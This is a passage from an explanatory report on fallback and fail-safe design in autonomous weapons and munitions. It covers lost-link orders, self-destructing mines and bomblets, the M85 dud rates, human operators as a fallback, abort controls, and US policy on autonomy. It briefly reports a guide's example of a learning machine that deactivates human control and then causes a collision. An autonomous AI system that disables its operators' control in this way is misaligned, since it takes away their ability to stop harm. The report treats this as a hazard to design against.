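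DSP-14 leaves one large gap because it lets an operator approve a specific group of targets as well as an individual one. If the operator approves a particular parked tank, the drone only has to find that tank again, but if the approval covers every tank in a convoy, the target classifier determines which vehicles belong to the group. If the classifier wrongly includes a vehicle with high confidence, the drone could attack a vehicle that no human ever looked at and kill the people inside.

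Expiring approvals also let an enemy cancel an attack by jamming the drone until the approval runs out, without having to damage it. This military disadvantage is greatest for mobile targets, whose approvals have to be short. A commander may be tempted to extend every approval to two hours, but that would remove most of the protection that the time limit gives.

### Ordered to fire just before the link failed

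Designers have to decide a lot in advance, as an example in the Department of Defense guide shows. A drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. It has live weapons and standing instructions to return to base if the link fails. Some time later, the link recovers.

Suppose the target is a lorry, the order goes out at noon and the link is down from two seconds later until nine minutes past. When the link comes back, the operator could be facing any of four situations:

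- The drone received the order but had not yet fired. If its software treats the order as unfinished business, it may turn round and attack a place where the lorry no longer is.
- The order never arrived. The communications system kept it in a queue and delivers it at nine minutes past, when it looks like a new order.
- The operator cancelled the attack while the link was down. If the cancellation arrives before the order, the drone may discard the cancellation and obey the order.
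- The drone fired before the link failed. The operator doesn't know this, repeats the order and causes a second attack.

The guide suggests measures for most of these problems. Designers should consider limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid and how many such messages the system keeps. The drone should process its orders in the correct sequence and only in the state and mode for which the operator intended them. It should also record its last known state, so that the operator can check whether it has fired before giving it another order.

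Since the planned response to a lost link was to return to base, the drone should presumably keep flying home with its weapons locked after the link returns, until it receives a new order. ArduPilot's default would instead send the aircraft back to the part of the mission that the lost link interrupted. Anyone arming such an aircraft would need to change that setting, which ArduPilot allows.

A different mission plan could let the drone complete the attack within five minutes of losing the link and lock its weapons after that. Either plan can work if the crew and the software follow the same one. If the operator thinks a lost link cancels the order but the drone's software keeps it active for five minutes, someone may send a patrol to inspect the lorry just as the drone attacks. Locking the weapons also has no effect on a missile that has already left the aircraft.

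## How is a munition made harmless when it misses or runs out of time?

After a crew launches a missile or torpedo or lays a mine, only equipment that the weapon already carries can make it harmless if it misses or no target appears. Diplomats wrote rules for this in 1907.

Hague Convention VIII requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. It also requires a moored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

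Engineers have to tie each rule to something a machine can sense. A clock can measure an hour. The pull of a mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so that the mine becomes harmless when the cable snaps, much as a broken rail turns a railway signal red. A simple torpedo can't detect that it has passed a ship, so its designers can instead have it sink when its fuel or battery runs out.

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetism. But the article concludes that it did influence customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

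### Torpedoes that came back

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired the last torpedo of its patrol at a damaged transport ship near Formosa, now Taiwan. The torpedo curved left, broke the surface and circled back. The captain called for emergency speed and turned hard, but the torpedo still hit the submarine's stern. Nine of the crew survived, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*. Of the other 23 torpedoes Tang fired on that patrol, 22 had hit enemy ships.

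USS Tullibee may also have been sunk by its own torpedo, but the evidence is weaker. The submarine fired two torpedoes at a transport on 26 March 1944, and an explosion shook it a minute or two later. The Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* relies on the account of the only survivor, who was sure that a torpedo had circled back because the crew knew where the enemy escorts were. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) identifies Tang's torpedo as a new model, the Mark 18, but notes that nobody knows which type sank Tullibee. The Navy never completely stopped the older Mark 14 from circling either.

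Sperry had proposed a remedy decades earlier in *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, a patent filed in 1916 and granted in 1922. It adds a second gyroscope, separate from the one that steers. An electromagnet holds the engine's throttle open against a spring. If the torpedo turns too far from its course, the second gyroscope breaks the electrical circuit and the spring shuts the throttle. A loss of power should stop the torpedo in the same way.

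The cut-off works because a circling torpedo moves away from its starting point until it has turned through 180 degrees, and only then begins to come back. If a jammed rudder held a torpedo in a circle 400 metres across, a cut-off set at 120 degrees would stop it on the way out, about 350 metres from where the crew fired it.

Submarines often fire at an angle and let the torpedo turn onto its course, and this turn could trigger the engine cut-off as if it were a fault. Sperry therefore added a gear that blocks the cut-off until the engine has made a set number of revolutions. During that delay nothing would stop a torpedo with a jammed rudder, so the delay has to be shorter than the time the torpedo needs to circle back to the submarine. Stopping the engine protects the submarine but leaves a live warhead in the water, so the torpedo is not "harmless" as the Hague rules require.

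Homing torpedoes brought a new danger, because a torpedo that steers towards ship noise can hit the ship that launched it. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes the safeguards American engineers used. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft had a switch that turned off the homing above a depth of about 40 feet, which protected ships on the surface. Torpedoes fired by submarines against escort ships had the opposite switch, which turned off the homing below a set depth. Some models also ran straight for a distance before searching, or had a device to prevent circling.

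These switches resemble the fixed rules of a runtime monitor. A torpedo of the 1940s couldn't tell a friendly ship from an enemy one, but it could measure its depth and stay below a set ceiling. However, a torpedo with a 40-foot ceiling couldn't attack an enemy submarine on the surface. Even with these precautions, a homing torpedo once chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

### How a fuze stays safe

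The fuze sets off the warhead and prevents it from exploding at any other time. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. Fuzes of the Second World War began to require two independent physical signs before a weapon could arm. Typical signs are the hard push of a launch, the spin of a shell or the rush of air past a falling bomb. If a shell falls off a lorry, it may get a hard push, but its fuze shouldn't arm without the spin as well.

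Suppose each of a fuze's two locks opens by accident once in 1,000 rough journeys. If the locks are independent, both will open on about one journey in a million. But if a single cause, such as a hard drop, opens both once in 10,000 journeys, both will open about 100 times as often as that. Guidelines in another set of slides published by NDIA therefore define two locks as independent only if the failure or subversion of one doesn't affect the other and the two sense different things (speed and acceleration don't count as different).

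The same guidelines recommend that the fuze have its own sensors, separate from those that guide the weapon, so that a false position or a frozen camera in an autonomous weapon can't open the locks. They also report that the Army's fuze reviewers want self-tests to check only that the wiring is intact, without operating the safety features. This conflicts with the usual advice to exercise a fallback regularly, but it makes sense because opening a lock on a live warhead to test it removes the lock's protection.

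Designers also delay arming for as long as they can. The delay lets the munition get far enough from its crew that an early explosion won't hurt them. It also means a missile whose motor fails just after launch lands with its locks still closed. Once the locks have opened, however, they don't stop the munition from attacking the wrong target.

If an electrically fired munition arms and then fails, it may still hold enough energy to explode. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an American fuze-safety standard that a newer revision replaced in 2017, requires the fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or reaching the end of its armed life. The design must also ensure that no single cause can stop the drain. The explosive remains after the energy is drained, and a disposal team cannot easily confirm from outside that the drain worked.

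### Destroyed, neutralised or deactivated

A munition that finds no target can be made harmless in three ways. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty restricting landmines and booby-traps that is usually called Amended Protocol II, defines each one separately.

| Method | What happens | What it leaves on the ground | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | A mechanism destroys the munition | Fragments | The explosion may hurt anyone nearby |
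| Self-neutralisation | A mechanism makes the munition inoperable | An intact munition, explosive included | The mechanism may fail, and nobody can easily tell |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | An intact munition, explosive included | The timing depends on how fast the part runs out |

Self-deactivation is the closest of the three to a classic fail-safe design, because a battery runs down without any mechanism having to work. But it is too slow for a munition that could hurt someone in the next minute, such as a shell from the land-based Phalanx gun that misses its target. These shells explode when their tracer burns out, because they would otherwise land on the people around the base.

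Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine has deactivated.

### The treaty figures for 10,000 mines

Amended Protocol II requires at least 90 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by rockets, artillery or aircraft to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

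Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate. After 30 days, up to 1,000 may remain on the ground. After 120 days, no more than 10 may still work. But a farmer or a clearance team can't tell which ones work and has to treat every remaining mine as live.

If self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of mines, the most the treaty allows, the back-up may fail in only 1 per cent of those. A common-cause failure could easily break that limit. If cold weather stopped the self-destruct timer and preserved the battery in one mine out of 200, 50 mines in every 10,000 would still work, five times as many as the treaty allows.

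The percentages cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that jams before it activates doesn't count towards either one, even though its explosive is still on the ground. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages. Armies may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without any timer, provided that they mark, fence and guard the area and clear it before they leave.

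The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all anti-personnel mines, even those that self-destruct, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its percentages are now the main treaty limit on how long their scattered anti-personnel mines may stay dangerous.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The best field evidence on self-destruction concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams. One artillery shell scatters 49 of them. Each is designed to explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a timed charge should destroy it a few seconds later. Manufacturers claimed that fewer than 1 per cent would fail.

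Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in the 2006 war. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, worked out how many had failed. They used empty shell casings and the separate parts from the shells' bases to establish how many shells had opened over each site, and multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Clearance teams then searched on and below the surface for unexploded bomblets, or duds. The researchers also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already destroyed, if they could establish where those had been. They got firm results for three sites.

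| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aytarun, first site | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | 10 per cent |
| Aytarun, second site | 3 | 147 | 17 | 12 per cent |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12 per cent |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 42 | 11 per cent |

The study left out shells that failed to open properly, because they are poor evidence of how well the bomblet itself works. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left another 43 duds. Counting those duds would raise the failure rate there to 25 per cent, closer to what people living nearby faced.

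There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Eight shells are a small sample, and Israel has not released its firing records. King and colleagues acknowledge that their list of sites came from reports of duds, so a strike that left none would not be on it. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while the country was leading talks on a treaty against cluster munitions.

None of this makes the 1 per cent claim plausible. If only one bomblet in 100 failed, about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Israel reportedly fired about four million bomblets of all types, which would be only about 82,000 shells even if every bomblet had been an M85. The true average could still be lower than 10 per cent. Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations clearance programme in southern Lebanon, told Inter Press Service for its 2007 story *Lebanon* that the average was at least 6 per cent.

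When Britain fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent, or about 760 duds. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total, but nobody recorded the finds systematically. In Lebanon, an M85 dud killed a woman in April 2007 when she disturbed it while gardening.

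### Why the tests looked better

Test ranges usually have hard ground, on which the impact fuze works well. The self-destruct charge is therefore seldom needed, and a good overall result is only weak evidence that the charge works. King and colleagues consider the conditions in Lebanon fairly favourable too, because the ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was well kept and the gun crews were under little stress. They expect worse results from old stocks fired into mud or thick vegetation.

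Another weakness of the M85 is that a single fault can disable both the impact fuze and the self-destruct charge. They share a detonator, and neither works unless the bomblet finishes arming. If each failed independently in 10 per cent of bomblets, 1 per cent would remain unexploded. But if 8 per cent never finish arming, at least 8 per cent will remain unexploded, however reliable the self-destruct charge is.

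Some defenders of the M85 quote a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which leaves out duds that the manufacturer considers safe, such as those that never armed. But Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* reports that 19.4 per cent of the unarmed M85 duds exploded in a test that imitated rough handling and transport. The self-destruct charge can also make clearance harder, since a dud that has one can go off in two ways.

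### What the cluster munitions treaty exempts

During the treaty talks, some governments wanted to exempt any bomblet that could self-destruct, or any with a failure rate below 1 per cent. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, did neither. It exempts a weapon only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
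- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 meets none of these conditions. An inspector can check most of them by examining the weapon, whereas a failure rate of 1 per cent takes hundreds of tests to establish and may not hold in war. Limiting the number of submunitions also reduces the harm when the electronics fail. At a 10 per cent failure rate, a shell carrying nine submunitions leaves about one dud on average, compared with five for a shell of M85s.

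The third condition requires a submunition to find and attack its own target, which in effect makes it a small autonomous weapon. The treaty therefore allows these weapons partly because they are autonomous. Self-destruction deals with a submunition that finds no target, but it doesn't help if the submunition mistakes a bus for a tank.

Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions, republished the M85 study in response to Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention in March 2025. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects recent claims that "enhanced safety mechanisms" have solved the problem, but contains no new field trials. Its argument about scale is still hard to dispute. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each leave 47,500.

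### When a loitering munition finds nothing

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target or runs out of energy. It carries only one warhead, so it can't litter a field as a cluster shell does. But it may fly for an hour without finding a target, and its designers have to plan for that.

A munition that misses or runs out of time can fly back and land, crash at a preset point, or blow itself up in the air. Returning saves an expensive weapon but brings a warhead back to the crew. Crashing at a preset point requires navigation, and if the munition's estimate of its position is wrong, it may hit a village instead of the empty field chosen for the crash. The crash may also fail to set off the warhead, as happened with three of the four stray drones in Finland. Blowing up in the air works almost anywhere, but the fragments still fall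 to the ground. An operator who aborts an attack also needs one of these options, because the munition is still in the air and has less energy than before.

The M85 shows that a munition's self-destruct should work independently of its attack system. If the self-destruct draws power from the flight battery, a munition that circles until the battery is flat can no longer fly or destroy itself. A separate power source solves this but could keep a warhead dangerous after a crash, so it has to drain soon afterwards.

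Suppose an army launches 1,000 loitering munitions and 400 find no target. If the method chosen to make them harmless fails 1 per cent of the time, as a manufacturer might promise, an average of four live munitions end up on the ground. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the average is 40. An independent back-up that deactivates 99 per cent of those failures would reduce the 40 to 0.4, but someone would still have to collect 40 unexploded warheads.

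Late arming probably helps more than any of these endings. If one lock stays closed until the final dive, a munition that never attacks never arms, and the crew can recover it at much lower risk. It is hard to find a physical sign that the attack has begun, because a steep dive can also mean that the drone has stalled and is falling. Designers may therefore have to require a software command as well as the dive, and then a software fault can leave the warhead unarmed when it hits a real target.

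The percentages in Amended Protocol II don't apply to a drone that explodes when it dives onto a target. It is less clear whether they apply to a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle. Under the protocol, a munition is a mine if it sits on or near the ground and is designed to explode when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. A drone whose software attacks whatever drives past arguably fits that description. If it does, and it targets vehicles, the protocol would require it to go dead after its mission, but only to the extent feasible.

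## Can a human operator be the fallback?

Several of the fallbacks described so far rely on a human operator. The patrol boat with a broken classifier hands control of its gun to the operator, and the air-defence gun with one tracker left fires only on an operator's order. These fallbacks work only if the operator notices the problem, understands it well enough and acts in time.

The case for relying on people is that they can recognise an absurd answer that nobody anticipated. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report an attack. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

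A human operator can also call off an attack seconds before impact. In April 1999, an American crew over Serbia was steering a missile towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The missile was apparently working properly, so a check for onboard faults would not have stopped it.

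In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington research institute CNAS, Scharre (2016) uses both cases to argue that a human can be a fail-safe. He adds that a soldier who receives the coordinates of his own base as a target can dismiss them as an error.

These are successes, but people also approve bad shots, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado in 2003. Scharre argues that an operator can't always prevent the first mistake but can often stop the next one.

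### The same mistake in every machine

To show what difference an operator makes, Scharre considers what would happen if four different weapons used the same flawed program, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target? | How far can it search? | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator, before launch | A narrow area, for about four and a half minutes | One |
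| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon | A wide area, for over two and a half hours | One |
| Drone that asks before each shot (hypothetical) | The operator | A wide area | One per approval |
| Drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | The drone | A wide area | As many as it has missiles |

After one bad result, the operator can stop launching HARMs or deny a drone permission for its next attack. But the operator may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air, and a drone that doesn't need permission may keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

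The danger grows when many machines run the same software. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line because of a flaw that testing had not revealed.

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission. If the drones fail independently, an average of one per mission will attack the wrong target, and ten or more will do so in fewer than one mission in ten million. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, the average is still one per mission, but all 100 drones fail together in about one mission in 100 and none fail in the rest.

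Scharre thinks people are much less likely than machines to fail together, because different people in the same situation reach different conclusions. That is probably true of thousands of soldiers who each see the target for themselves, but it is less true of operators who had the same training and watch the same faulty display. Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to trust the system.

### How many wrong attacks before someone stops them?

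Let *n* be the number of machines with the flaw and *r* the rate at which each one attacks wrong targets. Let *T* be the time an operator needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the weapons stop. The number of wrong engagements before they stop is then roughly:

*N* = *nrT*

*N* can't be higher than the ammunition allows. The table compares one gun, which engages a target every five seconds and has ammunition for 20 engagements, with 100 identical drones, which each carry four missiles and attack once a minute.

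| Time to stop the weapons | One gun | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 8 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 33 |
| 2 minutes | 20 (no ammunition left) | 200 |
| 8 minutes | 20 | 400 (no missiles left) |

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that every target is wrong and that every drone meets the conditions that trigger the flaw. If only a tenth of the drones do, the drone figures in the first three rows fall by a factor of ten.

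The formula also helps to test the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon. The Department of Defense directive requires a design that lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. It doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable or how quickly the operator must be able to act. If a commander would accept at most two wrong engagements, the operator has ten seconds to stop the gun but only 1.2 seconds to stop the drones. An operator with the same button for both could therefore stop the gun in time to meet the definition but have no realistic chance of doing so with the drones.

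If the weapon might mistake an airliner for a target, even one wrong engagement is unacceptable, and an operator who reacts to the first shot is too late. The weapon would have to announce each target and wait before firing, which takes time that a ship under missile attack may not have.

### How quickly do people take over?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators missed more submarines as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half-hour it took a double step. The observers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

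A supervised weapon may be harder to watch, because it might fail only once in several months. Suppose the gun's operator usually stops it after 20 seconds but misses a quarter of failures, and in those cases the gun fires until it runs out of ammunition. The average number of wrong engagements doubles, from four to eight.

People also need time to take control after a clear request. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment in 2017 in which 26 drivers took over from an automated car in a simulator. The drivers typically needed about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. There was no emergency, so they had little reason to hurry.

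In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation.

None of these people had to stop a weapon that was attacking the wrong targets, so the experiments give only a rough idea of *T*. Operators can take much longer in real emergencies because they may not understand what has failed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left a cooling valve closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. A repair tag hid one indicator light, and the other had failed. The Apollo 13 astronauts and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings.

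People can also make a minor fault worse. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the pilots correctly identified the lost readings within 11 seconds. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they then misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

A weapon operator sometimes has an easier job, because they can stop a drone from firing at the wrong lorry before anyone knows why it went wrong. But if a defensive gun starts firing at both missiles and friendly aircraft, the operator has to either work out which tracks are threats or stop the gun and leave the ship undefended.

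### Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns, each with a crew of four, stood in a line 20 metres apart at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left towards the others and fired a burst that killed nine soldiers and injured 15. South Africa's defence minister gave this account to parliament (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

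Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota put it at 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, cites eight shells in two seconds. At the normal rate of 550 rounds a minute, one barrel would take about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shots and would fire only one in an eighth of a second.

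*9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), an early newspaper report, gave a very different account, with hundreds of shells fired and an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun. Emptying the two 250-round magazines it mentions would have taken about 27 seconds, long enough for someone to try. The minister's statement mentions no such attempt. If his figures are even roughly right, the burst was over before the crew could react, even though they were right beside the gun.

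There were several explanations for the accident:

- **A software fault.** ITWeb reported that the army was investigating this possibility, though its spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical.
- **A jammed shell.** An expert from the defence publisher Jane's suggested that a shell had gone off in the breech, ignited other ammunition and sent the turret spinning, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).
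- **A broken linkage.** The army's board of inquiry found that the connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and a selector lever had broken, as Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports.
- **Missing end-stops.** Richard Young, a defence IT expert, told Engelbrecht that the stops which should have kept the gun within a safe arc were apparently not in place. He blamed negligence, which the board and the police had ruled out.

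The broken linkage is the best-supported explanation. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, and a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The crews had also set the guns to manual, which meant aiming at the target and clamping the barrels in place. Young could still be right about the end-stops, since a broken linkage could explain why the gun swung and missing stops could explain why it swung so far.

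Outsiders can't fully check the board's reasoning because the army did not publish the report at the time. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* records an opposition demand for its release under a later defence minister.

The gun at Lohatla was not choosing targets, although commentators sometimes describe it as a robot running amok. The sheared pins show that a hardware flaw can recur across a fleet, much as a software flaw can. A metal end-stop would have been a better fallback than a person, because it works even if nobody notices the fault.

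### What an abort control needs

An operator who notices a failure in time still needs a way to stop the machine. Precept DSP-8 of the Department of Defense guide calls for an abort function that moves the system to a safe state and alerts whoever is in control.

An operator's command first has to reach the weapon. Scharre notes that operator-supervised weapons in use in 2016 were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where the controls were wired and the crew could physically disable the weapon. An operator hundreds of kilometres away depends on a radio link and on software at both ends. A single hack could then make the weapon attack the wrong targets and lock out the operator.

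A human fallback also requires a weapon that responds to its operator's commands. The guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own command path, so that one fault doesn't disable both. One of its examples is a machine that deactivates human control while learning to get round obstacles, then has a collision that the operator could have prevented. A weapon that doesn't respond to commands can cause problems even if it never fires, because friendly troops have to stay out of its range.

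Designers then have to decide what an "abort" command stops, which could be the gun, the vehicle, the machine's learning or its autonomous behaviour. According to the guide, they should list the functions that each abort command covers. An aircraft can't simply stop, so in one of the guide's examples, a drone whose flight pattern brings it near another aircraft aborts the pattern and goes to a different waypoint.

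In a large group, some machines may miss the command. If each of the 100 drones has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an order to stop, on average one will continue. The guide therefore recommends that operators be able to abort a single machine that ignores a group command. They would also need a display showing which one it is.

Finally, the control needs protection against accidents and enemies. Requiring two separate messages, as the guide advises for safety-significant commands, makes an accidental abort less likely but adds to *T*. For most weapons, a reasonable compromise would be to require one authenticated message to stop firing and two to restart. The drone boat that capsized a towboat in 2025 shows why releasing a lock should be harder than stopping. On a ship's defensive gun, however, a forged order to stop could let a missile through, so stopping may need as much protection as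 restarting.

For training and range tests, the guide suggests considering whether several people should be able to order a ceasefire. That would shorten the time to notice a problem, because any of them could act. In combat, each additional control would also be another one that an enemy could capture or imitate.

### Giving the operator a better chance

Designers and commanders can change every term in the formula. They can give each operator fewer machines, which should make a failure easier to notice. But if ten operators each supervise ten of the 100 drones, all 100 still share the same flaw. If an operator notices it after 20 seconds but can stop only ten drones, the other 90 keep attacking, so the first person to notice needs a command that stops the whole fleet.

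Slower firing helps more directly. If each drone may attack only once every ten minutes, a 20-second response allows about three wrong attacks instead of 33. The commander could also send in five drones, allow each only one attack, and hold back the other 95 until an operator has checked the results. A shared flaw would then cause at most five wrong attacks before the check, however slow the operator is. Scharre compares a human who approves each engagement to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

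Limits on area and time reduce the number of wrong targets a weapon can find. The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or request more input. A Harpy limited to searching open sea for ten minutes is much less likely to find the wrong radar than one that searches a coastline for two hours.

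Some fast defensive weapons can still wait for a human. C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, aims automatically and blocks fire around friendly aircraft. Before it fires at each target, an operator only has to confirm that the target is a real rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

The same approach could fail against a mass attack. If eight missiles approach a ship together, a gun that waits for confirmation before each shot may stop only one or two. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval, mainly for this reason. He compares the problem to fast chess, where a human with 30 to 60 seconds per move doesn't improve a computer's play and may introduce mistakes. The operator's most useful decision may be whether to turn on automatic mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

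## What do the rules require, and what is disputed?

Treaties require some mines and submunitions to become inactive after a time, but no treaty requires a particular fallback for autonomous weapons in general. The United States has a detailed public policy on these weapons, and diplomats in Geneva spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to start negotiating a treaty. Neither the policy nor the talks have settled whether a weapon that fails should stop or carry on.

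### How the American directive changed

The Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, made administrative changes to it in 2017, and replaced the whole text in 2023. Several of the changes in the 2023 version affect what a weapon does after a failure.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
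| If the weapon can't keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Lost or degraded link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Goal for failures | Minimise those that could lead to unintended engagements or loss of control | Reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives |
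| Tests of a new operating state | Required | Required as the Pentagon's test office directs |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the radio is dead, because a jammed drone can seek an operator's input without getting any. The 2012 text probably meant that the drone should wait for an answer, and the 2023 text makes this clear. If no answer comes, the drone has to end the engagement.

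The 2023 text dropped the rule on lost links. That rule had required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost contact, could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The new text mentions "communications degradation" only in its list of possible causes of failure.

Dropping the rule has less practical effect than it seems. Suppose a company designs a drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has marked, but chooses its own targets when an enemy jams it. This drone would have needed approval from three senior officials under the 2012 text, and it needs the same kind of approval under the 2023 text because it has an autonomous mode.

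The two versions differ more if the drone chooses its own targets by accident. The 2012 rule covered anything the drone might do without a link, intended or not, so its makers had to design against this failure. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers *intend* it to engage, so accidents fall only under the general duty to minimise failures. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide still contains much the same rule as the 2012 version, but only as advice.

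The 2023 version of the directive added a statement that minimising failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets", but it doesn't specify how many unintended engagements are acceptable. It sets no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on them.

The last row of the table applies to fallbacks because a fallback is an operating state too. If engineers update a drone so that it circles for ten minutes before flying home, they have added a state or changed one. The 2012 text required tests of every such change. Under the 2023 text, DOT&E, which lost most of its civilian posts in 2025, directs how much testing is done.

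### What the directive leaves to designers

The duty to end an engagement or get an operator's input depends on the engagement's limits, such as its time and area, not on whether the weapon has malfunctioned. A drone that is working properly must stop or ask its operator if the target leaves the permitted area. But a drone whose classifier has mistaken a school bus for a rocket launcher could attack within the permitted time and area without detecting any reason to stop.

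Designers could use the directive's "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to close part of this gap. For example, a commander might forbid attacks in poor visibility, but that rule would not prevent an attack on a bus on a clear day.

Ending an engagement stops the attack but doesn't determine what the machine should do next, such as whether an armed aircraft should circle, return or come down in a field. For a ship's gun, ending the engagement may let a missile through. The directive makes no exception for that case, so the limits that commanders set beforehand have to be wide enough for the gun to stop incoming missiles.

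Most new autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before they enter service. Before development, reviewers check that the design keeps engagements within their limits, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and minimises the probability and consequences of failures. Before the weapon enters service, they check that the military can monitor changes that could cause failures, such as new surroundings or different data, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

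Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review. In 2012 the exemption covered supervised weapons that protected crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text extends it to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and to networked weapons positioned away from the base they defend. If one of these remote weapons malfunctions, nobody at the base can disable it by hand, and the link to it may have failed too.

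The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A weapon that skips the review must still end any engagement it can't complete within its limits, because the waiver doesn't cover that requirement.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms at all. That probably puts the drone-boat accidents of 2025 outside it.

### American and British policy since 2023

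*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president directed the armed forces and national-security agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, Tan argued that the Pentagon should update its definitions of autonomous weapons but did not need to overhaul them.

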